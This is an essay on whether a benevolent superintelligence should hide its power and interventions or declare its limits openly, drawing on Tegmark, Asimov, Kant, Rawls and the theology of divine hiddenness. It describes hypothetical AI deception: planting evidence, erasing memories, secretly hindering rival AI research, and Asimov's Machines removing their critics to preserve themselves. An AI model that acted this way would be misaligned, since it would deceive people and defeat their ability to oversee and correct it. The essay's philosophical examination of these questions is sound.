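# Covert and Transparent Restraint by a Benevolent Superintelligence

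## What it means for a superintelligence to hold back, openly or in secret

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. Some thinkers imagine a benevolent one that could overrule humans on any matter but mostly leaves them alone. Whether the people in that world govern themselves may depend on what they know. The superintelligence could hide its power and let people believe that they manage on their own, perhaps averting a disaster now and then without telling anyone. Or it could announce what it will do and what it will never do. Philosophers, political theorists and theologians have long argued over similar questions about benevolent despots, state secrets and a God who does not show himself.

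### The machine, its intentions and its restraint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Those domains include engineering, forecasting, persuasion and concealment, so such a machine could hide from people if it wanted to, and it could probably talk them into things.

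Benevolence means that the machine aims at the good of human beings. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, distinguish a "getting started" problem, how to tell machines clearly enough what to aim for, from a "destination" problem, that people who rely on superior moral guides may give up their autonomy. Assuming benevolence means making the large assumption that somebody has solved the first problem, so that we can examine the second alone. It deliberately leaves open what people's good includes. That good might consist of health, safety and happiness, or it might also include running their own affairs, and a machine that served the narrower good would behave differently from one that served the wider.

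A superintelligence shows restraint when it has the power to intervene but doesn't use it, or uses it only within limits. One reason for a benevolent machine to hold back is that help can harm the person who receives it. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes two ways in which help from a much stronger agent goes wrong. The help can be so strong that outcomes no longer depend on what people choose, and people can come to think it so reliable that they stop using their own strength. This over-reliance comes from belief, so a machine might try to prevent it covertly, by pretending that no help will come and then helping anyway. Yudkowsky considers this and objects that people may want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

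Suppose a town votes to build a dam. The engineers have misjudged the rock on one side of the valley, and a flood some years later would break the dam. Nobody in the town knows this, but the superintelligence does. It can secretly strengthen the rock, warn the town, or do nothing.

A superintelligence overrides a decision when it replaces what that decision would have settled with what it prefers. Cancelling the vote would plainly be an override. Strengthening the rock is harder to classify, because it gives the town the standing dam it wanted but prevents the breach that its choice of design and site would have caused. This is help if judged only by the town's aim, but an override if judged by what its decision would have led to. A warning is also an intervention, since it may change what happens, but it works through a decision that the town still has to make for itself.

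### Self-determination, of a person and of a people

Self-determination means that people decide the course of their own lives and societies. Philosophers usually call this autonomy when it concerns a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-rule into two components: the capacity to rule oneself, and deliberation and choice that are independent of manipulation by others. Freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move her to act are her own. Price and Vold imagine ethical machines so good at limiting people's options that nobody notices the fences. A person limited in this way has lost some freedom. By this distinction, whether she has also lost autonomy depends on whether the limits have shaped what she wants.

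The philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of the word "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal, and a set of rights. Under a superintelligence, people can have the capacity without the condition. The townspeople keep their full ability to deliberate and vote, whatever happens to the rock afterwards.

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl adopt Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is the author of her own life. They add that she must at least have caused the relevant parts of her life, even if it already matches her aims. A town whose dam was secretly strengthened has what it wanted, but it is debatable how far the town brought this about.

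The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984), an official reading of the first article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, repeats that all peoples freely "determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". States must not interfere in one another's internal affairs, and they must also take positive action to help peoples exercise this right. These duties bind states, and nobody has written them for machines. A superintelligence that adopted both would find it hard to stay out of the town's decision while also helping the town, which is missing a fact about the rock, to be in a position to make one.

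Political theorists disagree about what the right to self-determination protects, and Gadomski's *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination* sorts their views into two families. On the negative view, a people is self-determining to the extent that outsiders do not interfere with it. On the positive view, it must actually govern itself, which Avishai Margalit and Raz describe as groups shaping their environment and their fortunes "by their own actions". Lovett and Zuehl take a positive view, arguing that citizens govern themselves when state policy expresses intentions that the citizens hold jointly. They imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A very unjust society would have strong reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl think it would still lose something, even though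 nobody would hold power over anybody else.

Gadomski doubts that large states achieve self-government in this sense even now, because it is unclear who belongs to the "self" and how far millions of people can control what their state does. If citizens of existing democracies have only slight authorship of their politics, a superintelligence has less of it to take from them than the ideal suggests.

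### Four things to hide

A superintelligence can conceal its existence, its capabilities, the policy it follows, and its individual interventions. Concealing its existence also conceals the rest, since nobody can know the policy of a machine they have never heard of. The other three can be concealed separately. People might know the machine as a competent adviser on crops and tax forms without knowing that it could alter bedrock. They might know the full extent of its power but not whether it ever uses that power. Or they might know that its policy is to prevent any accident that would kill more than a thousand people, but never learn which accidents it prevented.

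*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark that sit at opposite ends of this range. A "protector god" hides well enough that many people doubt it exists, while a "benevolent dictator" runs society with everybody's knowledge.

The legal literature on secrecy distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones, which helps describe cases between open and fully secret restraint. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called a secret shallow when the people it is kept from know or suspect that they have not been told something, and deep when they have no idea. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applies the distinction to governments. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency suspects it has any such evidence. Pozen treats depth as a continuum and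 measures it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. By these measures, a superintelligence known to one head of state or a dozen engineers, or due to reveal itself in fifty years, is less deeply hidden than one that nobody will ever know about.

Depth matters because citizens can challenge the keeper of a shallow secret and demand disclosure, while those kept from a deep one are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers", as the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson point out. Scheppele went further and presumed deep secrets to be unjust, partly because she associated them with bad faith. Pozen notes that her account leaves out deep secrets kept for the other person's benefit, such as a surprise birthday party. A benevolent superintelligence in hiding would be keeping such a secret, but on a scale so much larger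 that the party example offers little guidance.

### Silence, withholding and deception

A superintelligence can also hide something in different ways. It is silent if it says nothing when nobody has asked, it withholds if it declines to answer when asked, and it actively deceives if it leads people to believe something false. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson likewise distinguishes withholding information from deception, which he roughly defines as intentionally causing false beliefs, and from lying, which requires an insincere statement.

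People can deceive others without using words. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) includes Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A superintelligence would deceive people in a similar way if it strengthened the rock and then planted survey data to make the rock appear to have been sound all along.

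Philosophers disagree about whether staying silent can be deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one can deceive by omission, for instance by not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus. On their account, a superintelligence deceives people if it stays silent while knowing that they believe themselves to be the most capable minds on Earth. James Mahon's definition is narrower, requiring a deceiver to bring about evidence on which the false belief rests. For him, someone who merely prevents another person from learning a truth keeps that person "in the dark". Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking that it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* presents a middle view, in which deliberate withholding becomes deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion and the withholder wants that result.

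People living under a hidden superintelligence are like the person who says Riga, because they falsely believe that they manage alone, rather than simply lacking a belief about the machine. A hidden-hand design, in which the machine protects people while leaving them to believe this, therefore counts as deception on Ellin's view, because the machine wants them to believe it. On Mahon's view, much depends on whether the machine acts. If it does nothing, it produces no evidence. If it strengthens the rock, the dam becomes evidence, since a dam that survives a great flood gives everybody reason to think that the design was good. If the machine means people to draw that conclusion, it has deceived them, even though it planted no documents.

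A machine that wants to conceal its existence cannot openly refuse to answer a question, because the refusal would reveal that it exists. When somebody asks whether anything is there, it can only stay silent or deceive them. A machine that everybody knows about can refuse, but it has to do so whether or not it has acted. If it says "no" when asked about each dam it has left alone and declines to comment on the others, people will soon work out which dams it has strengthened.

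### Four cases

Whether a superintelligence intervenes is separate from whether it discloses what it does. Under non-intervention, events go as they would have without it. Under quiet correction, it changes an outcome without letting the people affected know. On most days, those people couldn't tell which policy it was following, but quiet correction leaves them with more false beliefs. Suppose a town builds a dam on unsound rock. If a hidden superintelligence lets the dam fail, the townspeople still don't know it exists, but what they learn about dams is accurate. If it secretly prevents the failure, they also wrongly believe the rock is sound, and may build the next dam on the same kind.

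Crossing conduct with disclosure gives four cases.

| | Hidden | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| **Never intervenes** | The dam breaks. The town puts it down to bad engineering, correctly, and never learns that anything could have prevented it. | The machine announced long ago that it would not step in. The dam breaks, and the town knows that the machine could have prevented it. |
| **Sometimes corrects** | The machine strengthens the rock unseen. The dam stands, and the town credits its engineers. | The machine has announced that it prevents deadly failures. It warns the town, or it strengthens the rock and reports having done so. |

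People may drown in both cases in the upper row, so anyone who favours either must explain why a benevolent machine would allow it. In the lower row there is no flood, but the town has less of a part in its own history, and people disagree about how much is lost.

Two cases do not fit the table neatly. The first is a warning, which normally belongs in the declared column because it reveals that somebody knows about the rock. But a hidden machine could disguise a warning as a letter from a nonexistent retired geologist, and the town would then make its own decision using true information from a false source. A strict promise never to intervene would rule out warnings, while a looser one would permit advice and forbid only action. The second case is a machine that declares its policy but conceals its interventions, so its restraint is declared as a policy but covert in any particular case.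 The town then knows that some of its dams may be standing with the machine's help, but not which ones.

### Where the positions part

Some argue that a superintelligence should stay hidden, because people who believe the outcome depends on them will keep deciding, building and learning. Others argue that it should declare its limits, because people can run their own lives only if they know what it will and will not do. A third group holds that neither is enough, because a power that people cannot control dominates them whether it is hidden or open. Still others would let it keep particular secrets as long as the rules on what it may keep secret are public and open to challenge, an arrangement known as second-order publicity.

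The disagreement turns on five questions:

- Do people still steer their lives when something quietly corrects the results? If the strengthened dam is no longer the town's achievement, a hidden machine that intervenes has defeated its own purpose.
- Can people govern themselves without knowing their situation? This bears even on a hidden machine that never touches anything, since the town votes in ignorance of the most powerful agent in its world.
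- Is concealment itself a form of manipulation or override, or does it become one only when the machine also changes an outcome?
- What does knowing about a protector do to people? A town that expects rescue may stop paying for geological surveys. This is partly a matter of evidence, and the case for hiding leans on it heavily.
- Could humans ever verify a declared policy of non-intervention? A dam that stood by itself and a dam that a superintelligence strengthened without trace look the same to every inspector the town can hire, and the value of a declaration depends on whether anyone has grounds to believe it.

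## The case for a protector that stays hidden

People who want a superintelligence to stay hidden usually argue from what would go wrong if everybody knew about it. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) makes it easy to compare a hidden superintelligence with a known one, because its benevolent dictator and protector god are both friendly machines with almost unlimited power, but only the protector god hides.

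### A dictator everyone knows and a god many doubt

The dictator has ended poverty and disease. It has divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including a knowledge sector, a party sector and many pious sectors where it strictly enforces religious rules. Everyone wears a bracelet that lets the dictator watch, punish, sedate or execute them. Most people approve of the arrangement and find their lives fulfilling, at least at first.

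Over time, some people come to wish that humans had more say in shaping society, but they keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. Others resent particular rules, such as the limit on how many children they may have. The deeper complaint is that nobody needs anything people do, which leaves many with lives that feel pleasant but pointless. Scientists can rediscover things for fun, but the machine already has the answers, and inventors who want to improve life could just ask it for the improvement.

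The protector god tries to avoid this by letting people feel that their lives have a purpose, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control. Because it monitors everything humans do, it can make many small changes that nobody notices. If it had existed in the 1930s, Tegmark suggests, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could stop an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, and it could give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. Tegmark contrasts the two machines using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. The dictator serves the needs at the bottom, such as food, safety and pleasure, while the protector also serves the need for meaning.

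Tegmark himself names several drawbacks. Some religious people would object to a machine that tried to outdo their God, or that interfered with a divine plan in which people do good by their own choice. The protector must also let some preventable suffering happen, because narrowly averting every disaster would reveal its existence. He compares this with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know of German submarine attacks in advance but prevent only some of them, to keep their ability secret. People would also have much cruder technology than the machine, because it can give them only what they could understand and reinvent themselves. It may even have to hold back their science so that they never become able to detect it.

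Some people therefore die because the machine hides, and hiding also takes work. A hidden machine intervenes to help people, then intervenes again, or holds back, to stay hidden. In one version of the story, the machine's builders hand control to it, and it later erases everyone's knowledge that it exists. Tegmark also describes a "gatekeeper", a machine whose only goal is to stop anybody building another superintelligence, and which might secretly delete researchers' memories of their progress. A protector god would have much the same reason to interfere with AI research, since a second superintelligence might find the first.

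The comparison with the dictator also makes the protector look better than it should. People fear the dictator because of its surveillance and its death penalty, and it could give up both without hiding. To learn what hiding adds, we would have to compare the protector god with a publicly known machine that intervened just as seldom. Such a machine wouldn't frighten anybody into silence. The scientist would still have part of her complaint, since she would know that something had already proved the theorem she was working on. Hiding spares her that knowledge, but she still isn't the first to prove the theorem, and if the idea came to her in a planted dream, she didn't discover it herself either.

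### The Machines that would not explain themselves

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which four computers called the Machines plan the world economy in 2052, one for each region of the Earth. Their existence is public, but almost nobody knows what they are doing. They obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being. Small faults have appeared in their planning: World Steel has made twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine at Almaden is producing less than it should. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, can't have the Machines checked, because no human being understands how they work any longer. When he asks one of them about the steel problem, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

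Byerley finds that several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he plans to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an elderly robot psychologist, tells him he is mistaken, because the Machines use every act of disobedience as data for the next calculation. If a Machine knows how far an executive will depart from its advice, it can adjust the advice by that amount so that he still reaches the right result. The Machines also caused the faults that worried Byerley deliberately. Each fault was just large enough to make members of the Society lose their positions, and none did anyone serious harm. The Machines have reasoned that humanity would suffer if people destroyed them, so they are quietly removing from their posts the people who might do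 so.

Calvin thinks the Machines keep this secret because the knowledge would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which the Machines must avoid. People might also fight a change that was good for them, such as a return to farming, just because they were used to something else. When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it "never had any, really", because the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided that future.

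Her answer weakens the case for hiding more than she seems to notice. If people never had any control, the Machines can't be hiding to protect it, and can only be protecting people's pride. Her whole account is also a guess, as Byerley points out, supported only by her lifetime's experience with robots.

In Asimov's story, unlike in *Life 3.0*, the hidden protector has opponents. A machine that believes its own survival is good for everybody will count its critics among the dangers it protects people from. The managers who lose their jobs never learn that they were in a political conflict and lost. Byerley calls the Machines' secret rule horrible, even though he is probably a robot who has passed as human throughout his career. Calvin, who suspects this, once told him that a robot would make an ideal ruler, and that it would leave office after a decent term because it could not hurt people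 by letting them know that a robot had ruled them.

### Why God might stay out of sight

Avoiding hurt pride is a weak reason to deceive a whole species. Philosophers of religion have looked for better reasons to stay hidden, because many of them want to explain why a loving God doesn't make his existence obvious. Two of the best-known explanations appeal to freedom.

In the 1960s, John Hick argued that people need "epistemic distance" from God, meaning a gap in what they know. In his view, God wants people to develop good characters and to come to him of their own accord. If they lived from birth in the evident presence of an infinitely powerful and perfect being, they could hardly do anything except acknowledge him. God therefore puts them in a world that they are free to interpret as his creation or as nature running by itself.

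Michael Murray gave the argument a more exact form in "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God" (1993). He starts from a robbery. When a man with a gun demands your wallet, you hand it over, and nobody praises you for generosity. How far a threat compels someone depends on its strength, what Murray calls its imminence, and her "wantonness". Strength is how badly the threatened harm would hurt her. Spiegel, in a lecture on Murray's argument, distinguishes three kinds of imminence: probabilistic (how likely the harm is to follow), temporal (how soon it would follow) and epistemic (how clear the threat is to the person who faces it). Wantonness is her tendency to disregard her own well-being when somebody threatens her freedom. A sufficiently wanton person would let the robber shoot her rather than hand over her wallet.

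Murray applies these ideas to the traditional Christian teaching that God punishes those who reject him:

1. The punishment is eternal, so the threat is about as strong as a threat can be.
2. If people could also see the threat plainly, nearly all of them would feel compelled to obey, since hardly anyone is wanton enough to defy it.
3. People who obey under that much compulsion do not use their freedom in a morally significant way.
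4. God wants them to be able to use it in that way.
5. He must therefore weaken the threat, and he does so by leaving it unclear whether he exists, and so whether there is any threat at all.

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg instead concludes from God's absence that there is no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* sets out his argument, which begins with the claim that God, if he exists, loves everybody perfectly. Someone who loves you perfectly is always open to a relationship in which each of you is aware of the other, and never does anything to put that relationship out of your reach. But you can't begin such a relationship with someone you don't believe exists, and you can't make yourself believe by trying. If there were a God, then, the only nonbelievers would be people who had shut him out themselves. Schellenberg thinks many nonbelievers haven't done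 this, and he points to honest seekers who remain agnostics, cultures that never had the idea of a personal God, and people who have lost their faith and would love to have it back.

Hick and Murray give theists a way to resist the claim about openness, since a loving God might keep someone from belief for a time to protect her freedom. Schellenberg and others reply that a person can have this good within a relationship with God, because someone who knows that God exists can still struggle to do right and grow by struggling. They add that even if she does lose something, the relationship may be worth more.

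Stephen Maitzen cites figures that put belief in God at 95 per cent or more in Saudi Arabia and 5 per cent or less in Thailand. If God hides to protect people's moral freedom, it is hard to see why Thais should need so much more protection than Saudis. Devout people everywhere also do things they believe God will punish, which suggests that the threat compels them less than Murray supposes. Murray could answer that even the devout don't see hell as plainly as they would see a gun.

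### A protector without a hell

By Murray's reasoning, a benevolent superintelligence that punishes nobody could be completely obvious without coercing anyone, because it has no threat to conceal. His argument fits the benevolent dictator much better. The dictator's subjects face a severe, near-certain and immediate penalty, and they keep their objections to themselves, as Murray would predict.

A weaker version of his argument still holds. A machine that never punished people might still cancel decisions it disliked, and people who expected this would tend to choose whatever they thought it would allow. It could also stop helping, and that prospect might frighten people who relied on it for their medicine as much as punishment would. In both cases the pressure comes from what people expect the machine to do, so hiding would relieve it, but so would convincing people that the machine won't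 do these things.

Hick's argument carries over better because it doesn't depend on fear. People who know that something vastly wiser is watching may defer to it even without a threat. They might try to work out before every election which side it favours, treat its silence as approval, or behave decently only because it can see them. They might also take fewer precautions if they expected it to rescue them. People can't defer to a machine they don't know about, or wait for it to act. Of the theological reasons for hiding, this is probably the best.

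Even so, Hick's God wants people to find him eventually, whereas the protector wants to stay hidden forever. Ambiguity about his existence suits Hick's God, but similar ambiguity would be awkward for the protector. If many people doubt that the protector god exists, as Tegmark imagines, others presumably suspect that it does, and they would wonder after every near miss whether it had intervened.

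Much of Schellenberg's argument also doesn't apply here, because it rests on what love requires, and a machine can aim at people's good without wanting a relationship with them. Some philosophers suggest something similar about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that perfect love might resemble a surgeon's benevolence towards a patient more than a mother's love for her child. But defenders of a hidden machine still have to answer Schellenberg's challenge and show that people couldn't have the same good if they knew about the machine. A good teacher can hold back an answer, and her pupils still learn by working it out even though they know that she knows it.

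The debate also bears on the people whom a hidden protector lets die. Travis Dumsday argues that if God has good reason to permit nonbelief, he also has reason not to systematically prevent the consequences of wrongdoing, because doing so would make his existence too clear. The codebreakers in *The Imitation Game* reason similarly. Other philosophers argue that a loving God who let someone suffer horribly, for reasons she could not grasp, would at least assure her that he had a reason. A hidden machine that let a man drown to protect its secret can't give his widow that assurance, and she will go on believing that nobody could have saved him.

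### Acts that are right only in secret

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and secrecy can change the results. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked whether a utilitarian should allow exceptions to rules that everybody accepts as generally valid, such as telling the truth and keeping promises. Some exceptions would do good if a few careful people made them but harm if the public heard that they were acceptable. Sidgwick concluded that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another. He also thought it best for those who accepted this doctrine, known as esoteric morality, to keep it secret.

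*Secrecy in consequentialism* (De Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick. One of its examples, which also appears in the Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), is about a general and a deserter. The penalty for desertion is life imprisonment, but the soldier has two small children, and only one or two people whom the general trusts know about the desertion. The general gives the soldier duties behind the lines and orders his officers to destroy the records. The pardon does good only as long as it stays secret, because the army would fight less well if it learned that fathers of young children could desert without punishment.

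In a harder example, a surgeon is operating on a man's brain. Four other patients will soon die unless they receive his heart, liver and kidneys, and if he dies on the table, nobody will suspect the surgeon. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing the man would be right if the surgeon could be sure of saving the four and keeping the secret perfectly. But real surgeons never have such certainty. One who got away with it might try again in riskier circumstances, and if patients found out, they would be afraid to go to hospital. So it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider it.

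The reasons a human surgeon must not do the killing concern human weaknesses. A superintelligence might be able to keep a secret perfectly, foresee results with great accuracy and trust itself to go no further than it intended. Sidgwick's doctrine suits it better than it suits any human, so a consequentialist can make a strong case for a hidden protector. If the machine's help does people good only while they don't know about it, because knowing would make them careless or submissive, the machine should help them in secret and keep that policy secret too.

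The same reasoning would permit much more than repairs to dams. Hitler's stroke is a secret killing that saves lives, and few readers will object to it. But a machine that reasoned this way would also have to consider killing the surgeon's innocent patient, and anyone else whose death would save several others. An advocate of hiding who can't accept that has to give the machine a rule that it will keep even when breaking it would do good and nobody is looking. A straightforward consequentialist will find it hard to explain why the machine should keep it.

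### Government House

Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. The doctrine suits administrators, because a small class understands the real reasons for the rules and everyone else just lives under them. John Rawls and Bernard Gert object more generally that morality has to be public, so that the people it judges can know what it requires of them. Brad Hooker believes that people should follow the moral code that would have the best results if they generally accepted it, but he rejects esoteric morality as paternalistic and two-faced, even where it would do the most good. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer on whether people must be able to acknowledge moral rules openly, teach them, and use them to justify their behaviour to others.

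De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a definition of morality as public leaves out too much. A person still has to work out what she ought to do, and the right answer may sometimes be one that she shouldn't make public. They also doubt that paternalism and duplicity are always wrong. One of their examples comes from a Catholic textbook of medical ethics, in which a feverish and anxious patient asks a nurse about his temperature. According to the textbook, she may tell him that it is normal, so long as she silently adds "for somebody in your condition".

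How far Williams's charge applies to a superintelligence depends on what was wrong with the governor. Colonial governors often knew little about the people they ruled, and they served the interests of another country. A benevolent superintelligence has neither fault, by assumption. But even a kind and well-informed governor who kept his reasons to himself would have denied people the chance to tell him that he had misunderstood what they wanted. They at least knew who governed them, so they could petition him and in time get rid of him. People under a hidden protector can do neither, and they can't correct it if it is mistaken about what is good for them. The comparison with the nurse doesn't help much either, since her patient may recover, can ask to see the thermometer and knows there is a nurse.

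Esoteric morality also puts anyone who argues in print for a hidden protector in an odd position. De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge that philosophers who defend the doctrine may have reason not to do so openly. If people debated whether to build such a machine and voted in favour, they would all know about it unless they also voted to forget. They might vote to forget, and their consent would answer part of Williams's complaint, but their grandchildren would not have consented. If a few builders instead decided in secret for everyone else, the governors would be human.

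### Felt control and real control

An advocate of hiding has to decide what the machine is protecting, and one answer is the feeling of control. Tegmark comes close to this when he explains that his protector god permits some suffering because people's perceived freedom makes them happier overall. If only the feeling matters, the machine has to limit what people notice, but it has no reason to limit what it does. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes an extreme version of this idea. Its author, who admits to being confused, supposes that a superintelligence could understand people well enough to bring about any outcome it wanted. A well-meaning one would still give them decisions to deliberate over, but the choices and the outcomes would be "fake" in some sense, which the author finds unsettling. The scenario resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine,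 which Nozick thought people would refuse to enter because they want to do things and not just feel as though they are doing them.

The other answer is that hiding protects people's real control. If they knew about the machine, they might defer to it, wait for it or give up instead of continuing to settle their own affairs, even if it never did anything. This is the stronger position, but it requires the machine to actually hold back a great deal. A commenter on the forum post imagines a superintelligence with no slack in its preferences, which would arrange for someone to sip his water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 if the earlier sip were better by a tiny fraction of a per cent. A machine that wanted people to have real control would need enough slack to leave most of their bad decisions alone, including those it could put right without anyone noticing. Another commenter suggests that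 it might deliberately limit its own ability to predict what people will do.

The two answers lead to different policies for the town that builds its dam on unsound rock. A machine that aims to preserve only the feeling of control strengthens the rock, because the town will never know and will be proud of its dam. One that aims to preserve real control has a reason to hesitate. However responsible people feel, their decisions have little effect if the machine makes every dam, bridge and treaty succeed. It might intervene only to prevent irrecoverable disasters, such as a nuclear war that left nobody to govern themselves. The protector god of *Life 3.0* intervenes far more often, through many unnoticeable nudges.

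A hidden protector is therefore easiest to defend if it does very little. It would let some dams fail and some people drown, because people's control over their own affairs includes the power to make serious mistakes. Its defender still has to show that people can control their affairs while knowing nothing about the most powerful agent in their world, and that they would have less control if it told them what it would and would not do.

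## The case for openly declared limits

Supporters of declared limits think people would have more control over their lives if the superintelligence told them what it would and would not do. Defenders of hiding claim the opposite. Supporters argue that people can plan, make laws and take responsibility only if they know which results depend on them, so a superintelligence that wants them to do these things should tell them. The earliest philosophical support for this position comes from Kant, who thought that a ruler's need for secrecy was evidence of injustice.

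### A maxim that nobody could publish

In an appendix to "Perpetual Peace" (1795), an essay on how states could end war for good, Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Suppose a ruler's plan would fail if he announced its principle, because everybody would oppose him. If he can foresee that opposition without knowing anything about them in particular, Kant thinks the only possible explanation is that the plan threatens all of them with injustice.

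In one of Kant's examples, a small state divides the territory of a large one. The large state might think itself entitled to annex any neighbour in that position. If it announced this maxim, the small states would unite in time to stop it, or rival powers would compete for the territory. The large state has to keep the maxim secret, and Kant takes this as a sign that the maxim is unjust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's test is a thought experiment, so nobody has to publish anything. The imagined audience is an ideal and rational public. The test applies to the maxim behind an action, so it doesn't forbid every secret act. It is also purely negative, because it can show that a maxim is unjust but not that it is just.

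A hidden protector might act on the maxim "I will secretly rescue people from their worst mistakes, so that they go on believing that they manage alone". Publishing this maxim would destroy that belief, so the policy is unjust by Kant's publicity test, however many lives it saves. A policy of staying out of elections and preventing nuclear war, by contrast, would still work if the machine announced it.

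### Where the test misfires

Kant also says that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any rebellion, because publishing the threat won't make it harder to carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the awkward conclusion that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass Kant's test. A superintelligence could publish almost any policy and still enforce it, including the rules that Tegmark's benevolent dictator enforces with its bracelets. This doesn't refute Kant, who never claimed that passing the test made a maxim just, but it means that a superintelligence's willingness to announce its policy is very weak evidence that the policy is good.

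The test can also wrongly condemn a policy. A police raid on the local mafia would fail if its date were announced, yet there is nothing unjust about the raid. The natural reply is that the police should test a more general maxim, such as "the police may keep the dates of raids secret", which they could publish without undermining the raids. But Kant doesn't say how general a maxim should be, and some doubtful policies can pass the test if their maxims are made general enough.

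The philosopher David Luban imagines courts that aim at peace but let people believe the goal is justice, because people then accept verdicts more readily. The courts couldn't announce that policy, but they could safely announce the more general one that institutions may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this works best. A defender of hiding can likewise test the general maxim "a guardian may conceal its help where knowing about the help would spoil it". People who read this maxim would learn that a guardian might be hiding from them, but not whether one was.

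Kant does not explain why a policy that publicity would defeat should be unjust; he calls his principle "indemonstrably certain." Luban suggests that the failure is a sign of injustice only if people would defeat the policy at least partly for morally good reasons. Publicity would defeat the large state's plan because the small states would resist being absorbed. With a hidden protector, people who discovered it might stop inspecting their dams. If carelessness were the only reason the protector's plan failed, the failure would be little evidence that the plan was unjust. But people might also object to having their affairs managed secretly, and that would count against the plan by Luban's standard.

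Kant's test therefore can't settle the matter alone, but it raises a useful question for anyone who wants the machine to hide: whether people would merely misuse the knowledge or would have good reason to object.

### Rules that everyone knows

John Rawls wanted rules to be publicly known, not just fit to be published. As Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality*, Rawls traces this requirement through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant. For Rawls, everyone who takes part in an institution should know what they would know if its rules were the result of an agreement. They should also know that the others know this, and that the others know that they know it. It isn't enough for each person to know the rules separately. If every citizen had privately worked out that a protector existed, but each thought she was the only one, they still couldn't discuss it in parliament.

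The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several requirements in Rawls's condition. Principles of justice must not depend for their success on some people's ignorance of them, which rules out the hidden protector. They must be definite enough for people to know what to do, and people must be able to get the facts they need to apply them. People must also be able to see, at least roughly, how far others comply, though they needn't be able to check every individual. A rule against dropping litter meets this requirement because anybody can see how much litter there is, even if nobody knows who dropped it.

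These requirements were meant for human institutions, but they show why some declarations would be nearly worthless. Suppose the machine announces that it will intervene whenever this makes people better off overall. Rawls objected to principles that distribute welfare because nobody can measure welfare accurately, so citizens couldn't apply them. The machine might be able to measure it, but the town still couldn't predict what the machine would do about the town's dam. "I will prevent any accident that would kill more than a thousand people" is better, though the town would need a good forecast of how many people an accident would kill. "I will answer truthfully any question about whether a dam is safe" is better still, because the town knows that it only has to ask.

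Whether people could check that the machine was keeping to such rules is a much harder matter than counting litter.

### What a people needs to know to make its own laws

Rawls's followers give three arguments for public rules, and the most relevant here is about political autonomy. Citizens have an interest in understanding the constraints they live under and in being able to endorse the reasons for them. Someone who doesn't know about a constraint can't do either. It may never stop her from doing anything she wants to do, and she may approve of it if she learns of it later, but until then she neither accepts nor rejects it.

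A parliament debating a law on dam inspections has to compare the cost of the inspectors with the harm they would prevent. If a superintelligence will prevent every deadly breach anyway, the inspectors may be a waste of money. If it will never help, sacking them could kill thousands. Members who have never heard of the superintelligence will assume that no such help is coming. Even if they happen to pass the right law, they will have based it on a false belief about what depends on them.

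A constitution settles who may declare war, who may annul a law and who may remove the government. If a superintelligence can secretly do all of these things, the people who wrote the constitution have allocated only the powers it leaves them. If it had declared that it would prevent nuclear war and would never alter a law or a vote, they could have taken this into account, perhaps by drafting different emergency powers. They would also have known that they would have to change a bad tax law themselves.

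Susan Calvin's answer in Asimov's story was that people have always been at the mercy of forces they did not understand. Weather and markets are such forces, but people can study them and do a little better each century. A hidden superintelligence can frustrate every attempt to find out more, and it keeps people ignorant by a choice that it could reverse at any time.

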